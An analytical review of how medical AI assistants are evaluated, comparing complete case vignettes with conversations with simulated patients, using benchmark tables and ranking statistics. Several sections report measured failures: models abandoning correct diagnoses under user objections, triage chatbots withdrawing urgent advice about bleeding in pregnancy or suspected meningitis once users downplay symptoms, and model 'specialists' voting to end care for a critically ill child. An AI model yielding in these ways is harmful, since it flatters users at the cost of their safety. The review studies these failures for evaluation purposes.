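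Scores also fall on tasks outside the original six. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same method to questions whose answers require combining several facts. For ten models working from memory, the average score for overlap with the correct answer fell 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190. Letting the models look things up raised their scores, but they still scored lower in conversation.

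#### Medical cases

In medicine, the loss shows little sign of shrinking. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,387 diagnostic cases into records with 24 fields, such as symptoms and medication. Fifteen models either received the whole record or questioned a simulated patient who answered from it, for up to 20 turns. Accuracy on free-response answers was 13 to 39 points lower when the models had to question the patient.

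GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 31.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released more than a year later, fell from 63.5% to 24.7%, a slightly larger loss. Phi-4 lost the least, but that was still 40% of its initial 33.2%. The models' questions were nearly always relevant but covered only 10% to 37% of the fields in the record. Replacing the model that played the patient changed accuracy by no more than 2 points in a check on 100 cases, so the choice of simulator probably explains little of the fall.

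In the most recent comparison, from November 2026, Ravenda and colleagues used 1,000 published case reports. They tested light versions of current models and some older and smaller ones, and counted partly correct diagnoses as successes. The last column of the table comes from a further experiment, in which every model diagnosed the cases from the conversations that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted.

| Model | Complete case | Own conversation | Loss in points | GLM's conversation |
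|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

These losses are larger than GPT-4's 19 points in CRAFT-MD, but that doesn't mean models have got worse at conversation. The cases here are harder, there are no answer options, and the model has to think of each test before it can see the result. GPT-4o has lost from 17 to 48 points in the medical comparisons described here, depending on the cases, the answer format and whether it could request results. In this comparison, the four newer models at the top of the table lost between 32% and 48% of their original accuracy, while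 Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3, both from 2025, lost 59% and 53%. The newer models are also reasoning models and the other two are not, so the difference may have little to do with age.

Ravenda and colleagues call the whole difference between the first two columns the "gathering loss" because both versions draw on the same evidence. This attributes too much to gathering, because the conversation also spreads the evidence across turns, which lowered scores on general tasks even when nothing was missing.

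The last column shows that Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy when it worked from GLM's conversations, recovering 24.4 of the 34.3 points it had lost. Most of its loss therefore came from how it conducted the encounter. But the transcripts also included GLM's written descriptions of X-rays and other images, so some of the gain may come from GLM's better reading of images rather than its better questions.

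With conversations conducted by GLM, the best interviewer among the seven models, GPT-6 Luna recovered only 8.9 of the 36.5 points it had lost, remaining 27.6 points below its accuracy on the complete cases. Either GLM had also failed to obtain many of the decisive facts, or GPT-6 Luna could not make full use of them in conversational form. Rewriting GLM's transcripts as single paragraphs, as Johri and colleagues did with theirs, would help distinguish between these explanations.

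## Do the two methods rank assistants in the same order?

Most models keep roughly the same rank under both methods, but a few drop below models that they beat easily on complete cases. The order changes because some models lose many more points than others when they have to ask questions.

### Measuring the agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

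$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Because the formula squares $d$, one model that moves five places counts as much as 25 models that move one place each. Kendall's tau, an alternative, compares the models in pairs. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) uses both measures to compare leaderboards and describes tau as a measure of how consistently the two orders agree on each pair.

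### Fifteen models on 468 cases

In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested enough models to make comparing the rankings useful. Their benchmark, ROUNDS-Bench, has 468 cases from medical examinations, hospital records and published case reports, with 78 in each of six areas of medicine. In the static test, the model reads the complete record, names a diagnosis and lists three pieces of supporting evidence. In the interactive test, it starts with the patient's age, sex and chief complaint, and makes one request per turn for up to ten turns.

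When a model requests the history of the present illness, it receives that whole section of the record word for word, rather than answers to individual questions as in a conversation. The past medical history and the physical examination work the same way, so a model can get all three sections with three requests. With the man who thinks he has indigestion, a model would learn about the stairs simply by requesting his history. Tests are harder, because the model has to order each one by name. ROUNDS-Bench therefore mainly measures whether a model orders the right tests and stops at the right time.

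Only exactly correct diagnoses count in the scores below, and models with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

| Model | Complete record | Rank | Own requests | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.2% | 1 | 49.4% | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.4% | 2 | 48.3% | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 59.2% | 3 | 46.2% | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7% | 4 | 45.1% | 4 | 0 |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 53.4% | 6 | 44.9% | 5 | 1 |
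| Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 6 | 39.5% | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.4% | 6 | 33.9% | 11 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.4% | 8 | 39.1% | 7 | 1 |
| GLM-4-32B | 47.2% | 9 | 35.7% | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47.0% | 10 | 23.3% | 13.5 | 12.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.5% | 11 | 36.5% | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.5% | 12 | 34.0% | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0% | 13 | 23.3% | 13.5 | 0.25 |
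| Llama-3-8B | 36.8% | 14 | 24.8% | 12 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 15 | 0.9% | 15 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 56.5, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 56.5}{15 \times 224} \approx 0.90$$

The last row contains an error. A fall from 14.1% to 0.9% is 13.2 points, but the paper lists the loss as 8.1. Zhan and colleagues' average loss of 12.75 points is consistent only with the 8.1 figure, so the model's second score was probably 6.0%, which would still rank it last.

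The top four models are the same in both columns, in the same order. But three models that tied at 53.4% on the complete record have scores spanning 11 points in the other test. Of the 101 pairs of models that don't tie in either test, nine swap places, and seven of those include one of the two larger distilled DeepSeek models. "Distilled" means developers trained a smaller model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one, here DeepSeek-R1. Without the three distilled models, the correlation is 0.98.

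#### A different order for evidence

Zhan and colleagues also measured how often all three pieces of evidence came from information the model had obtained and clearly supported its diagnosis. This share fell by 24.36 points on average, nearly twice the fall in accuracy. Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked first for accuracy under both methods but eighth for evidence in the interactive test. It is unclear which model ranked first for evidence in that test, because the paper's text gives DeepSeek-v3 the highest score, 54.3%, while its table gives DeepSeek-v3 50.2%, behind two Qwen3 models.

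Gemini's diagnosis was correct in 49.4% of cases, and its evidence was fully sound in 42.5%, so it reached the correct diagnosis without fully sound evidence in at least 6.9% of cases. Zhan and colleagues call this "hallucinated reasoning" and consider it a safety risk because a doctor can't check a conclusion whose evidence is missing. The term is a little harsh, since some of these diagnoses may be sensible guesses from incomplete information.

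Their error analysis found that many diagnoses that were exactly right on the complete record became completely wrong in the interactive test, rather than slightly too general. They blame models that settled on a diagnosis too early or wasted requests, but don't count how often each happened. The steepest losses were in neurological, metabolic and kidney cases. They attribute the neurological losses to the detailed physical examination that diagnosis requires. This is not very convincing, because a single request releases the whole examination. Their explanation for kidney and metabolic disease fits the design better, since a model has to identify the particular blood tests and order each one.

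### Why some models drop

Zhan and colleagues suggest that the distilled models learned to reason about information they are given but not to decide what to ask for. Long reasoning alone can't be the problem, because the Qwen3 models also reason at length and three of them ranked in the top six under both methods.

The distilled models may also be bad at following the rules of the exchange. Oh and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version often failed to behave properly in their simulated clinic. In one example, it questioned the patient, requested a blood count and ended the conversation in a single message. Med42, a model with extra medical training, answered its own questions without waiting for the patient. Such a model would also lose marks in ROUNDS-Bench, which demands exact labels and one request at a time. Better instructions might fix this kind of failure, but they wouldn't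 be enough for a model that doesn't know which test to order.

Other studies show that poor information gathering can reorder models by itself. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 cases in two ways. The models either received the complete case or questioned a simulated patient and a "reporter" that supplied test results. Averaged over the five sets of cases, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.88. GPT-5-mini fell from second place with complete cases to fourth in conversation, behind DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6. It uncovered about 40% of the relevant facts, compared with 56% for DeepSeek.

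The most striking case is Meditron3-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B with additional training on clinical data. On complete cases, the extra training seemed to help slightly, with 37.9% correct against 35.9% for the original. In conversation, Meditron scored 12.9%, about half the original's 26.5%, so someone choosing by the static scores would have picked the model that was less accurate in conversation.

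Long and colleagues also split the work between two models. When GPT-5-mini did everything, in a version of the test that sent it back for missing information, it diagnosed 51.5% of cases. When the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini did the rest, the figure rose to 58.2%. With the roles reversed, it was 27.1%. GPT-5-mini was therefore better than Qwen2.5-7B at diagnosis but worse at asking questions.

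The November 2026 comparison by Ravenda and colleagues found a lower correlation, about 0.79 for seven models. GPT-6 Luna led on the complete cases but came third in conversation, behind GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Luna used nearly all of the 50 available turns. GLM requested markedly more tests than any other model.

When all seven models diagnosed the cases from GLM's conversations, their ranking returned exactly to the static one, with GPT-6 Luna first and Gemma 3 last. Some of the scores were close, so the perfect match is partly luck. Still, it is strong evidence that the models changed places because they gathered information differently, not because some are bad at reading conversations.

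*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found the same connection among 32 models that had to request data on blood cancers. The share of the available data that a model requested was the best predictor of its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.69. The models' written reasoning nearly always scored well on a clinical rubric, but those scores did not predict accuracy, so a tester couldn't identify the weak models by reading their explanations.

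### How much of this is chance?

With 468 cases, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The margin for a difference between two models is about 6.4 points, or somewhat less because both were tested on the same cases. Among the three models that tied at 53.4%, Baichuan's 11-point lead over the distilled DeepSeek model is therefore real, but Qwen3-8B, which scored between them, might be level with either. DeepSeek-v3 graded the answers and Qwen2.5-32B played the patient, and both were also among the 15 models tested. The grader wasn't told which model wrote each answer, but it could still have favoured answers that resembled its own.

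In the comparison by Ravenda and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna scored 7 points below GLM in conversation over 1,000 cases, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The three weakest models also ranked in a different order than they did on the static descriptions, but only a few points separated them. If only exactly correct diagnoses count, those three return to their static order, while GPT-6 Luna remains third.

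Two interactive tests can also disagree with each other. *KlinikeBench* (2026) changed the model that played the patient and found that the ranking stayed broadly the same but the leader changed. GPT-6 Astra came first when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient, while Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 tied for first when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In both cases the leaders came from the same developer as the simulated patient, which is suspicious, but there were only 50 tasks, and each change of patient required new conversations, so the results could have differed by chance. A static test that ranks a different assistant first than one interactive test does is therefore not necessarily wrong.

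Rankings can be unstable even without a simulated user. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared how systems ranked when tested through a programming interface and through the ordinary chat interface. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.96 on two of the nine benchmarks but only 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Most current models get nearly all of these problems right, so a few mistakes probably determine the order.

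A high correlation can also be misleading if the models differ widely in strength. In ROUNDS-Bench, scores on complete records run from 14.1% to 65.2%, and a conversation isn't needed to tell the models at those two extremes apart. Among the eight models between 42% and 54%, the correlation is just under 0.5. Most of that drop again comes from the two distilled models, since the correlation among the other six is 0.93. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) also warns that ranking correlations need caution, especially when the systems are closely matched.

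Oh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between static and conversational accuracy, rising to 0.94 for proprietary models. These are correlations between scores, not ranks. They tested only two proprietary models, so the 0.94 must pool results from several question sets. An easy set raises a model's score under both methods, which produces a high correlation even if the two methods disagree about which model is better.

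There is less evidence outside medicine. *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) compared coding models on fully specified problems and on incomplete ones where they received feedback. The models' ranking changed on all three sets of problems and with every type of feedback.

### The same order but a smaller lead

Even when the order stays the same, the size of the lead may change enough to affect which model is worth paying for. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this with real people, using 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Paid participants each received some of the questions and had to chat with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B before choosing an answer. The researchers also gave both models the questions directly.

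GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average when the models answered in free text without a user. When people went straight to the chatbot, those with GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than those with Llama. When people tried the question themselves before using the chatbot, the difference was 5 points. GPT-4o ranked higher each time, but someone who could run Llama cheaply on their own computer might reasonably accept a 5-point disadvantage.

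GPT-4o's lead shrank partly because people using it were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of these people weren't ignoring good advice. In the other conversations, the person had often left out information or asked a slightly different question. Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o, and people caught some of them. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and less accurate on 39%.

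ChatBench covers only two models, too few to test a ranking, but it does show that the static test is a limited guide to which questions people will get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using that model was only about 0.45. It would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two accuracies had differed only by chance.

The simulated user's results correlated more strongly with real people's accuracy than the static test's did, but only after the simulator was trained on real conversations from the study. On questions that Chang and colleagues had set aside for testing, the static test's correlations were 0.49 when the assistant was GPT-4o and 0.61 when it was Llama. With GPT-4o playing the user without that training, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.39. The trained simulator reached 0.63 and 0.65. The volunteers were answering assigned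 questions for a bonus of ten cents each, so people with problems of their own might behave differently.

### When a static ranking is good enough

The three medical comparisons with full scores for both methods (Zhan et al., Long et al. and Ravenda et al.) together contain 167 pairs of models without a tie. The table groups these pairs by the difference between the two models' scores on complete cases.

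| Lead on complete cases | Pairs of models | Pairs that swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | 32 | 12 (38%) |
| More than 5 and up to 12 points | 49 | 7 (14%) |
| More than 12 points | 86 | 0 |

A static lead of more than 12 points never reversed. That threshold depends on these models and cases, and the pairs overlap, so it is only a rough guide. The studies also scored only diagnosis. When the lead is under 5 points, the static ranking is not much use for choosing a model that will have to ask questions. In the JAMA puzzles, for example, GPT-4o led LLaMA-3-70B by 3.6 points on the vignettes but finished behind it in free-response conversations.

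All seven swaps in the middle row involve the distilled DeepSeek models, Meditron3-8B, GPT-5-mini or GPT-6 Luna. Each of these beat another model by more than 5 points on complete cases but fell behind it in conversation. Distillation or specialised medical training is a reason to distrust a lead of that size on complete cases, but there was no such reason to distrust the two GPT models. A tester can safely use complete cases to eliminate models that are far behind, but needs conversations to choose among the rest.

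## Which failures does each method reveal?

A static case description better tests what an assistant knows and how a single detail affects its answer. Conversations reveal failures that take more than one message to appear, such as asking useless questions or dropping good advice when the user objects. Revealing a case in stages or adding one scripted objection is sometimes enough to find these failures without a reactive simulated user.

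### Stopping too early

*Premature closure* is the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. *CLIMB* (2026) cites a study of diagnostic errors in internal medicine in which premature closure was the doctors' most common cognitive failing. Zhan and colleagues attributed some of the errors in ROUNDS-Bench to it.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, separated premature closure from poor questioning. They cut 1,035 cases into pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time, so the models didn't have to ask for anything. The diagnostic question came last in one version and first in the other. When it came first, they told the models to answer once they had enough information, and over 55% of answers came within the first two turns.

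GPT-5-mini answered 95.5% of cases from the American licensing exam correctly when it received the whole case at once, and 95.0% when the question came last. When the question came first, only 76.5% of its initial answers were correct, but 94.8% of its final answers were, after it had received all the evidence. The model could interpret the evidence but answered before it had all of it. Early laboratory results were especially likely to trigger a premature answer.

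Fang and colleagues credit the models with a strong capacity for self-correction because changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by up to 10.6 to 1. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, since the later messages supplied the missing evidence. A later correction also wouldn't help the man with indigestion if he left to buy antacids after the first answer.

A static test can catch a related fault, committing to an answer too soon. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 exam questions, and five leading models still picked a wrong one 55% to 81% of the time. The exam format may explain some of this, because a multiple-choice question implies that one of the options is right. But the models also gave inappropriate answers to 78% of 191 open-ended questions that doctors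 had written to trip them up.

### Asking questions that do not separate the possibilities

An assistant can also ask many questions and learn little. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), models that asked more questions in non-emergency cases tended to take better histories, but some asked several and still scored poorly. For the man with indigestion, "Does it burn?" is a weak question because he would say yes with either reflux or angina. Asking whether climbing stairs brings it on helps to tell them apart.

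*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in psychiatric interviews with 345 simulated patients. After each reply, the model under test listed the diagnoses it was still considering. Its next question earned credit if it helped distinguish between those diagnoses or checked a mandatory criterion for one of them. The table shows the results when GPT 5.6 Terra played the patient and judged the interviews.

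| Model | Correct diagnoses | Question score (0 to 1) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 0.47 | 8.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 73.9% | 0.43 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 0.55 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 0.32 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.4% | 0.24 | 19.4 |

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equally accurate, but GPT 5.4 took twice as many turns. Llama used nearly all of the 20 turns available and had the lowest accuracy. A vignette would show none of these differences because the case writer has already chosen the facts.

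The question score is a rough measure. It depends on the model's own list of candidate diagnoses, so a question can raise the score by distinguishing between two wrong ones. The score correlated moderately with psychiatrists' ratings of the same questions (0.46).

#### Sympathetic interviews that miss the evidence

In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built simulated psychiatric patients from 1,193 hospital records and compared language models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees. (The number of models is 12 in the paper's text but 11 in its results table.) Each interviewer questioned the patient, requested examinations, wrote a note, made a diagnosis and planned treatment.

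| | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found in the interview | 82.4% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 51.3% |
| Appropriate examinations requested | 91.9% | 71.1% | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Facts recorded in the note | 88.7% | 82.9% | 45.4% | 50.5% |
| Score for diagnostic category | 90.6% | 81.4% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| Score for specific disorder | 83.2% | 72.6% | 49.9% | 43.2% |
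| Expressed empathy (1 to 5) | 1.22 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.29 |

Yang and colleagues report that the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, trailed the experts by an average of 37.28 points over the first five rows. By the same average, GPT-5.5 trailed by 35.8. The widest gap was in requesting examinations, and some of it may reflect familiarity with hospital routine, because the examinations counted as correct were those that real hospitals had ordered.

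GPT-5.5 found 85% of the facts about the patient's main complaint but only 56% of those about mental status, which covers signs such as hallucinations and disordered thinking. Patients may not volunteer these signs, so an interviewer has to look for them.

Every model scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy, though four scored below the trainees. MedGemma-4B had the highest score, at only 2.16 out of 5, but was very poor at identifying the disorder. An automated evaluator rated empathy from the transcripts, and the experts may not have tried to console a simulated patient.

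One example shows that a model can respond sympathetically yet miss most of the relevant facts. A simulated patient said he was anxious and sometimes heard strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like someone whispering in his ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B said that this sounded frightening and exhausting, told him he wasn't alone and invited him to say more. Qwen3-14B scored 4 for empathy but uncovered only 7.5% of the relevant facts, while GPT-5.5 scored 1 and uncovered 90%.

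### Missing a false or contradictory statement

An assistant may ask good questions and still get false answers. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five models on 85 cases, using simulated patients whose behavior varied in controlled ways. Accuracy averaged 79% with cooperative patients. It fell by 3 points when patients occasionally contradicted themselves, by 10 when they withheld facts, and by 22 when they invented symptoms. Incoherent patients did not lower accuracy, apparently because their rambling replies revealed extra facts.

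Contradictions had little effect on the scores, but the models may still have overlooked them. The test scored the final diagnosis, so a model lost no points for overlooking a contradiction about an unimportant fact. To detect this failure, a grader would have to check whether the assistant asked which version was true.

A wrong diagnosis in this test is not always a failure. In one script, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo falsely reports slurred speech and blurred vision, which point to a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. An assistant that tells him to go to hospital gets the diagnosis wrong but gives sensible advice.

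Luo and colleagues' accuracy figures only weakly support their conclusion that asking more questions can recover withheld facts but can't compensate for invented ones. The two models that asked the most questions lost 19 and 20 points to invented symptoms, while the two that asked the fewest lost 22 and 31. Withheld facts lowered accuracy by 8 and 12 points for the first pair and by 9 and 14 for the second. Five models are too few to settle this, but thorough questioning may also help expose invented symptoms.

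### Giving way when the user objects

A correct answer is of limited use if the assistant abandons it at the first objection. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced MedQA-Followup to test for this in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, based on 1,273 licensing-exam questions. They use "shallow robustness" for resisting a misleading first message and "deep robustness" for keeping a correct answer under later challenge.

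The table gives average accuracy for each kind of message. Suggestions cited, for example, the opinion of a senior clinician or colleagues. Misleading information was a passage that made a wrong option look plausible or cast doubt on the right one.

| Model | Original question | Wrong suggestion in first message | Neutral request to reconsider | Wrong suggestion after answer | Misleading information after answer |
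|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.1% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 89.3% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 50.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 78.8% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 56.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 40.0% |

A wrong suggestion barely affected Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when it came in the first message, but cut it nearly in half when it came later. A test with only a first message would not have revealed this drop. The neutral requests, used as a control, show that a second turn by itself does little harm to most models. Claude was again the exception, mainly because one request to identify and remove its assumptions lowered its accuracy to 69.6%.

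The difference between shallow and deep robustness is less general than the paper's title suggests. It was small for the two GPT models, and MedGemma 4B did slightly better when the suggestion came later. The misleading passages caused the largest drops, down to 13.5% for Claude in the worst case. But Manczak and colleagues never put those passages in the first message, so the passages may have been more persuasive than the suggestions wherever they appeared.

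These objections were scripted, and most used the same wording for every question, so a tester can check for this failure with little effort and without a simulated user. A simulated user can vary the argument and keep pressing. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) scripts a frightened patient who first rejects a diagnosis because of what it would mean for his life, then asks for an interpretation that rules it out, and finally cites someone he trusts. He is not allowed to add symptoms or test results, so the assistant has no medical reason to change its diagnosis.

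### Withdrawing advice to seek help

*SIM-UT* tested three WhatsApp chatbots: a diabetes and lifestyle coach in Kenya, a hearing-support service in South Africa and a respiratory screening programme in India. The main failure over more than 5,000 turns, and a potentially dangerous one in triage, was that a chatbot recognised an emergency but withdrew its advice when the user played down the symptoms.

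In two conversations, simulated users revealed failures after a point where a vignette containing only the original symptoms would have recorded a correct answer. In Kenya, a simulated user who was 18 weeks pregnant reported vaginal bleeding, which the chatbot at first treated as urgent. When she suggested that it was only from sex and had already stopped, the chatbot agreed that light spotting was usually not a problem. In South Africa, a parent described a child with possible meningitis after an ear infection, then said that light seemed to bother him less. The chatbot called this "wonderful news".

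User satisfaction ratings probably wouldn't reveal this failure either, because people tend to like being told that they needn't worry.

The developers added explicit rules to the chatbots' instructions, but in Kenya this wasn't enough because some of the faults were in the software around the model. A "thanks" could end a conversation while a safety concern was still open. Requesting a clinician's review sent the user back to the main menu, so a new mother's message about voices telling her to harm her baby reached neither the chatbot nor a human. The rule for emergencies didn't mention pregnancy. The developers blocked the early endings, passed these conversations to human staff and rewrote the emergency rule. They also stopped the chatbot from carrying memory over between simulated users, after it addressed a farmer as a new mother.

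Before the changes, the Kenyan chatbot kept its urgent advice in 2 of the 9 scenarios in which users played down their symptoms. Afterwards, versions built on ChatGPT and MedGemma both kept it in every such scenario. In the bleeding case, the revised chatbot kept its urgent advice through six different excuses. In India, where the chatbot decides who can safely join an exercise programme, accuracy rose from 86% to 92% and unsafe enrolments fell from four to none.

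These figures probably overstate the improvement. The developers added scenarios in response to failures, so later rounds partly tested what they had just repaired, and the scenarios also differed between rounds. After the South African repair, the chatbot stopped reassuring the parent but never advised anything more urgent than visiting a "clinic or pharmacy soon", which is dangerously slow for suspected meningitis.

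### Gathering facts without acting on them

Some assistants obtain the right facts and then give poor advice. Liang, Qiu and colleagues looked for this in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (2026), using MedSP1000, a benchmark of 1,638 cases from published teaching materials for standardised patients. One model plays the patient, and another supplies test results and changes the patient's condition as the case unfolds. An evaluator then checks the whole conversation against the original educators' scoring criteria (24,602 in total).

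The table shows the percentage of criteria each model met.

| Model | Patient care | Medical knowledge | Use of the health system | Communication | Learning from practice | Professionalism | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 66.6 | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.9 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 29.8 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.1 | 49.9 | 47.1 | 54.8 | 29.6 | 61.4 | 56.6 |
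| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 48.4 | 47.3 | 52.9 | 27.0 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 55.6 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 27.5 | 60.1 | 51.5 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 47.9 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 37.2 | 17.1 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| MedGemma | 44.6 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 43.9 | 39.5 |

Every model was weakest at "learning from practice", which includes acknowledging errors and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, usually without being prompted. The two medical models came last on every skill.

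In a case about nutrition in pregnancy, GPT-5.5 carefully worked out how much fish the patient ate from each source, but it never told her the recommended amount or answered her last two practical questions. In another case, five copies of GPT-5.5 acted as specialists and voted on each step. Three voted to end the encounter with a seriously ill two-year-old because they thought the child was stable, overruling the two who objected that basic resuscitation hadn't started.

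A score of 60.4% is hard to judge without scores from medical students on the same cases. Checklists also reward thoroughness, as critics of the OSCE complain, and most models met more criteria in longer conversations. Liang and colleagues argue that good results on static tests don't carry over to these encounters, but they didn't run the same cases as vignettes, so their study can't show how much the conversation contributed to the scores.

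### Losing track of earlier facts

In MedSP1000, models' performance mostly didn't decline as conversations grew. A decline would be expected if they were forgetting what patients had told them. Only Baichuan-M3 did worse in the longest conversations, which were about as long as its context window.

In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) did find a decline. They collected 2,437 exchanges from a Reddit forum where patients asked verified medical professionals questions, then tested five models on 238 of them. Each model answered the patient's first question and then the follow-ups, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the professionals' replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

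Errors also clustered. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer but 6.3% of the time after a fully correct one. Munnangi and Savage interpret this as one error leading to the next. But some patients' problems are harder than others throughout, which would produce the same pattern.

A control experiment tested the cause of the decline by replacing the model's earlier answers with the professionals' replies. If the model's own mistakes were misleading it, this should have helped, but GPT-5's score on the third question dropped further, from 59.0 to 50.0. Only Claude Haiku improved significantly, by 3.6 points. In the replayed conversations, the patients had written their follow-ups in response to the professionals, not the models. The control removed this mismatch, and most models still did no better.

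Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions are simply harder. That is the most likely explanation, though the professionals' replies averaged only 62 words and may have given the models less to work with than the models' own long answers. Either way, a falling score over several turns does not by itself show that an assistant has forgotten something. A clearer test would state a fact early, such as an allergy, and later ask a question whose answer depends on it.

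### What vignettes reveal better

When an assistant misdiagnoses a complete case, poor questioning can't be the reason. GPT-6 Luna got 16% of the complete cases wrong in the comparison by Ravenda and colleagues, and better questions alone would be unlikely to fix those errors. A wrong answer after a conversation is harder to explain, because the assistant may have lacked the necessary knowledge or never received the decisive fact.

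Vignettes are also better for measuring the effect of a single detail, because they allow exact control. One version of MedQA-Followup's first-message test added the patient's own mistaken diagnosis, which lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-4.1's by less than half a point. The same method would show whether an assistant takes the indigestion case less seriously when the patient is a woman.

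Conversations make such effects harder to see. If the patient's sex changes the assistant's first question, it may also change every fact that follows, and conversations differ from run to run anyway. Suppose that changing the man to a woman lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. The number of matched pairs of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

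$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,D}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in accuracy (0.05) and $D$ is the share of pairs in which one version gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. If $D$ is 0.07 with vignettes, the tester needs about 220 pairs. If random variation raises it to 0.35 in conversation, the tester needs about 1,100.

Conversations with simulated users might still be worth running, because static case descriptions can't show which questions an assistant would ask. An assistant could treat men and women identically when a description gives it all the facts, but ask women less often about exertion when it has to gather the facts itself.

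The table compares three methods: a complete vignette, a staged case or fixed script, and a reactive simulated user.

| Failure | Complete vignette | Staged case or fixed script | Reactive simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacking medical knowledge | Yes, most clearly | Yes | Hard to separate from poor questioning |
| Overreacting to one detail, such as age or sex | Yes, most clearly | Yes | Only with many more cases |
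| Answering too early | Partly, if the tester removes the right option or a key fact | Yes | Yes |
| Asking questions that don't separate the possibilities | No | No | Yes |
| Missing a contradiction | Only if the text contains one | Only if the script contains one | Yes, including whether the assistant asks about it |
| Giving way to an objection | No | Yes, for the scripted objection | Yes, under varied and repeated pressure |
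| Losing track of earlier facts | No | Yes | Yes, but harder to isolate |
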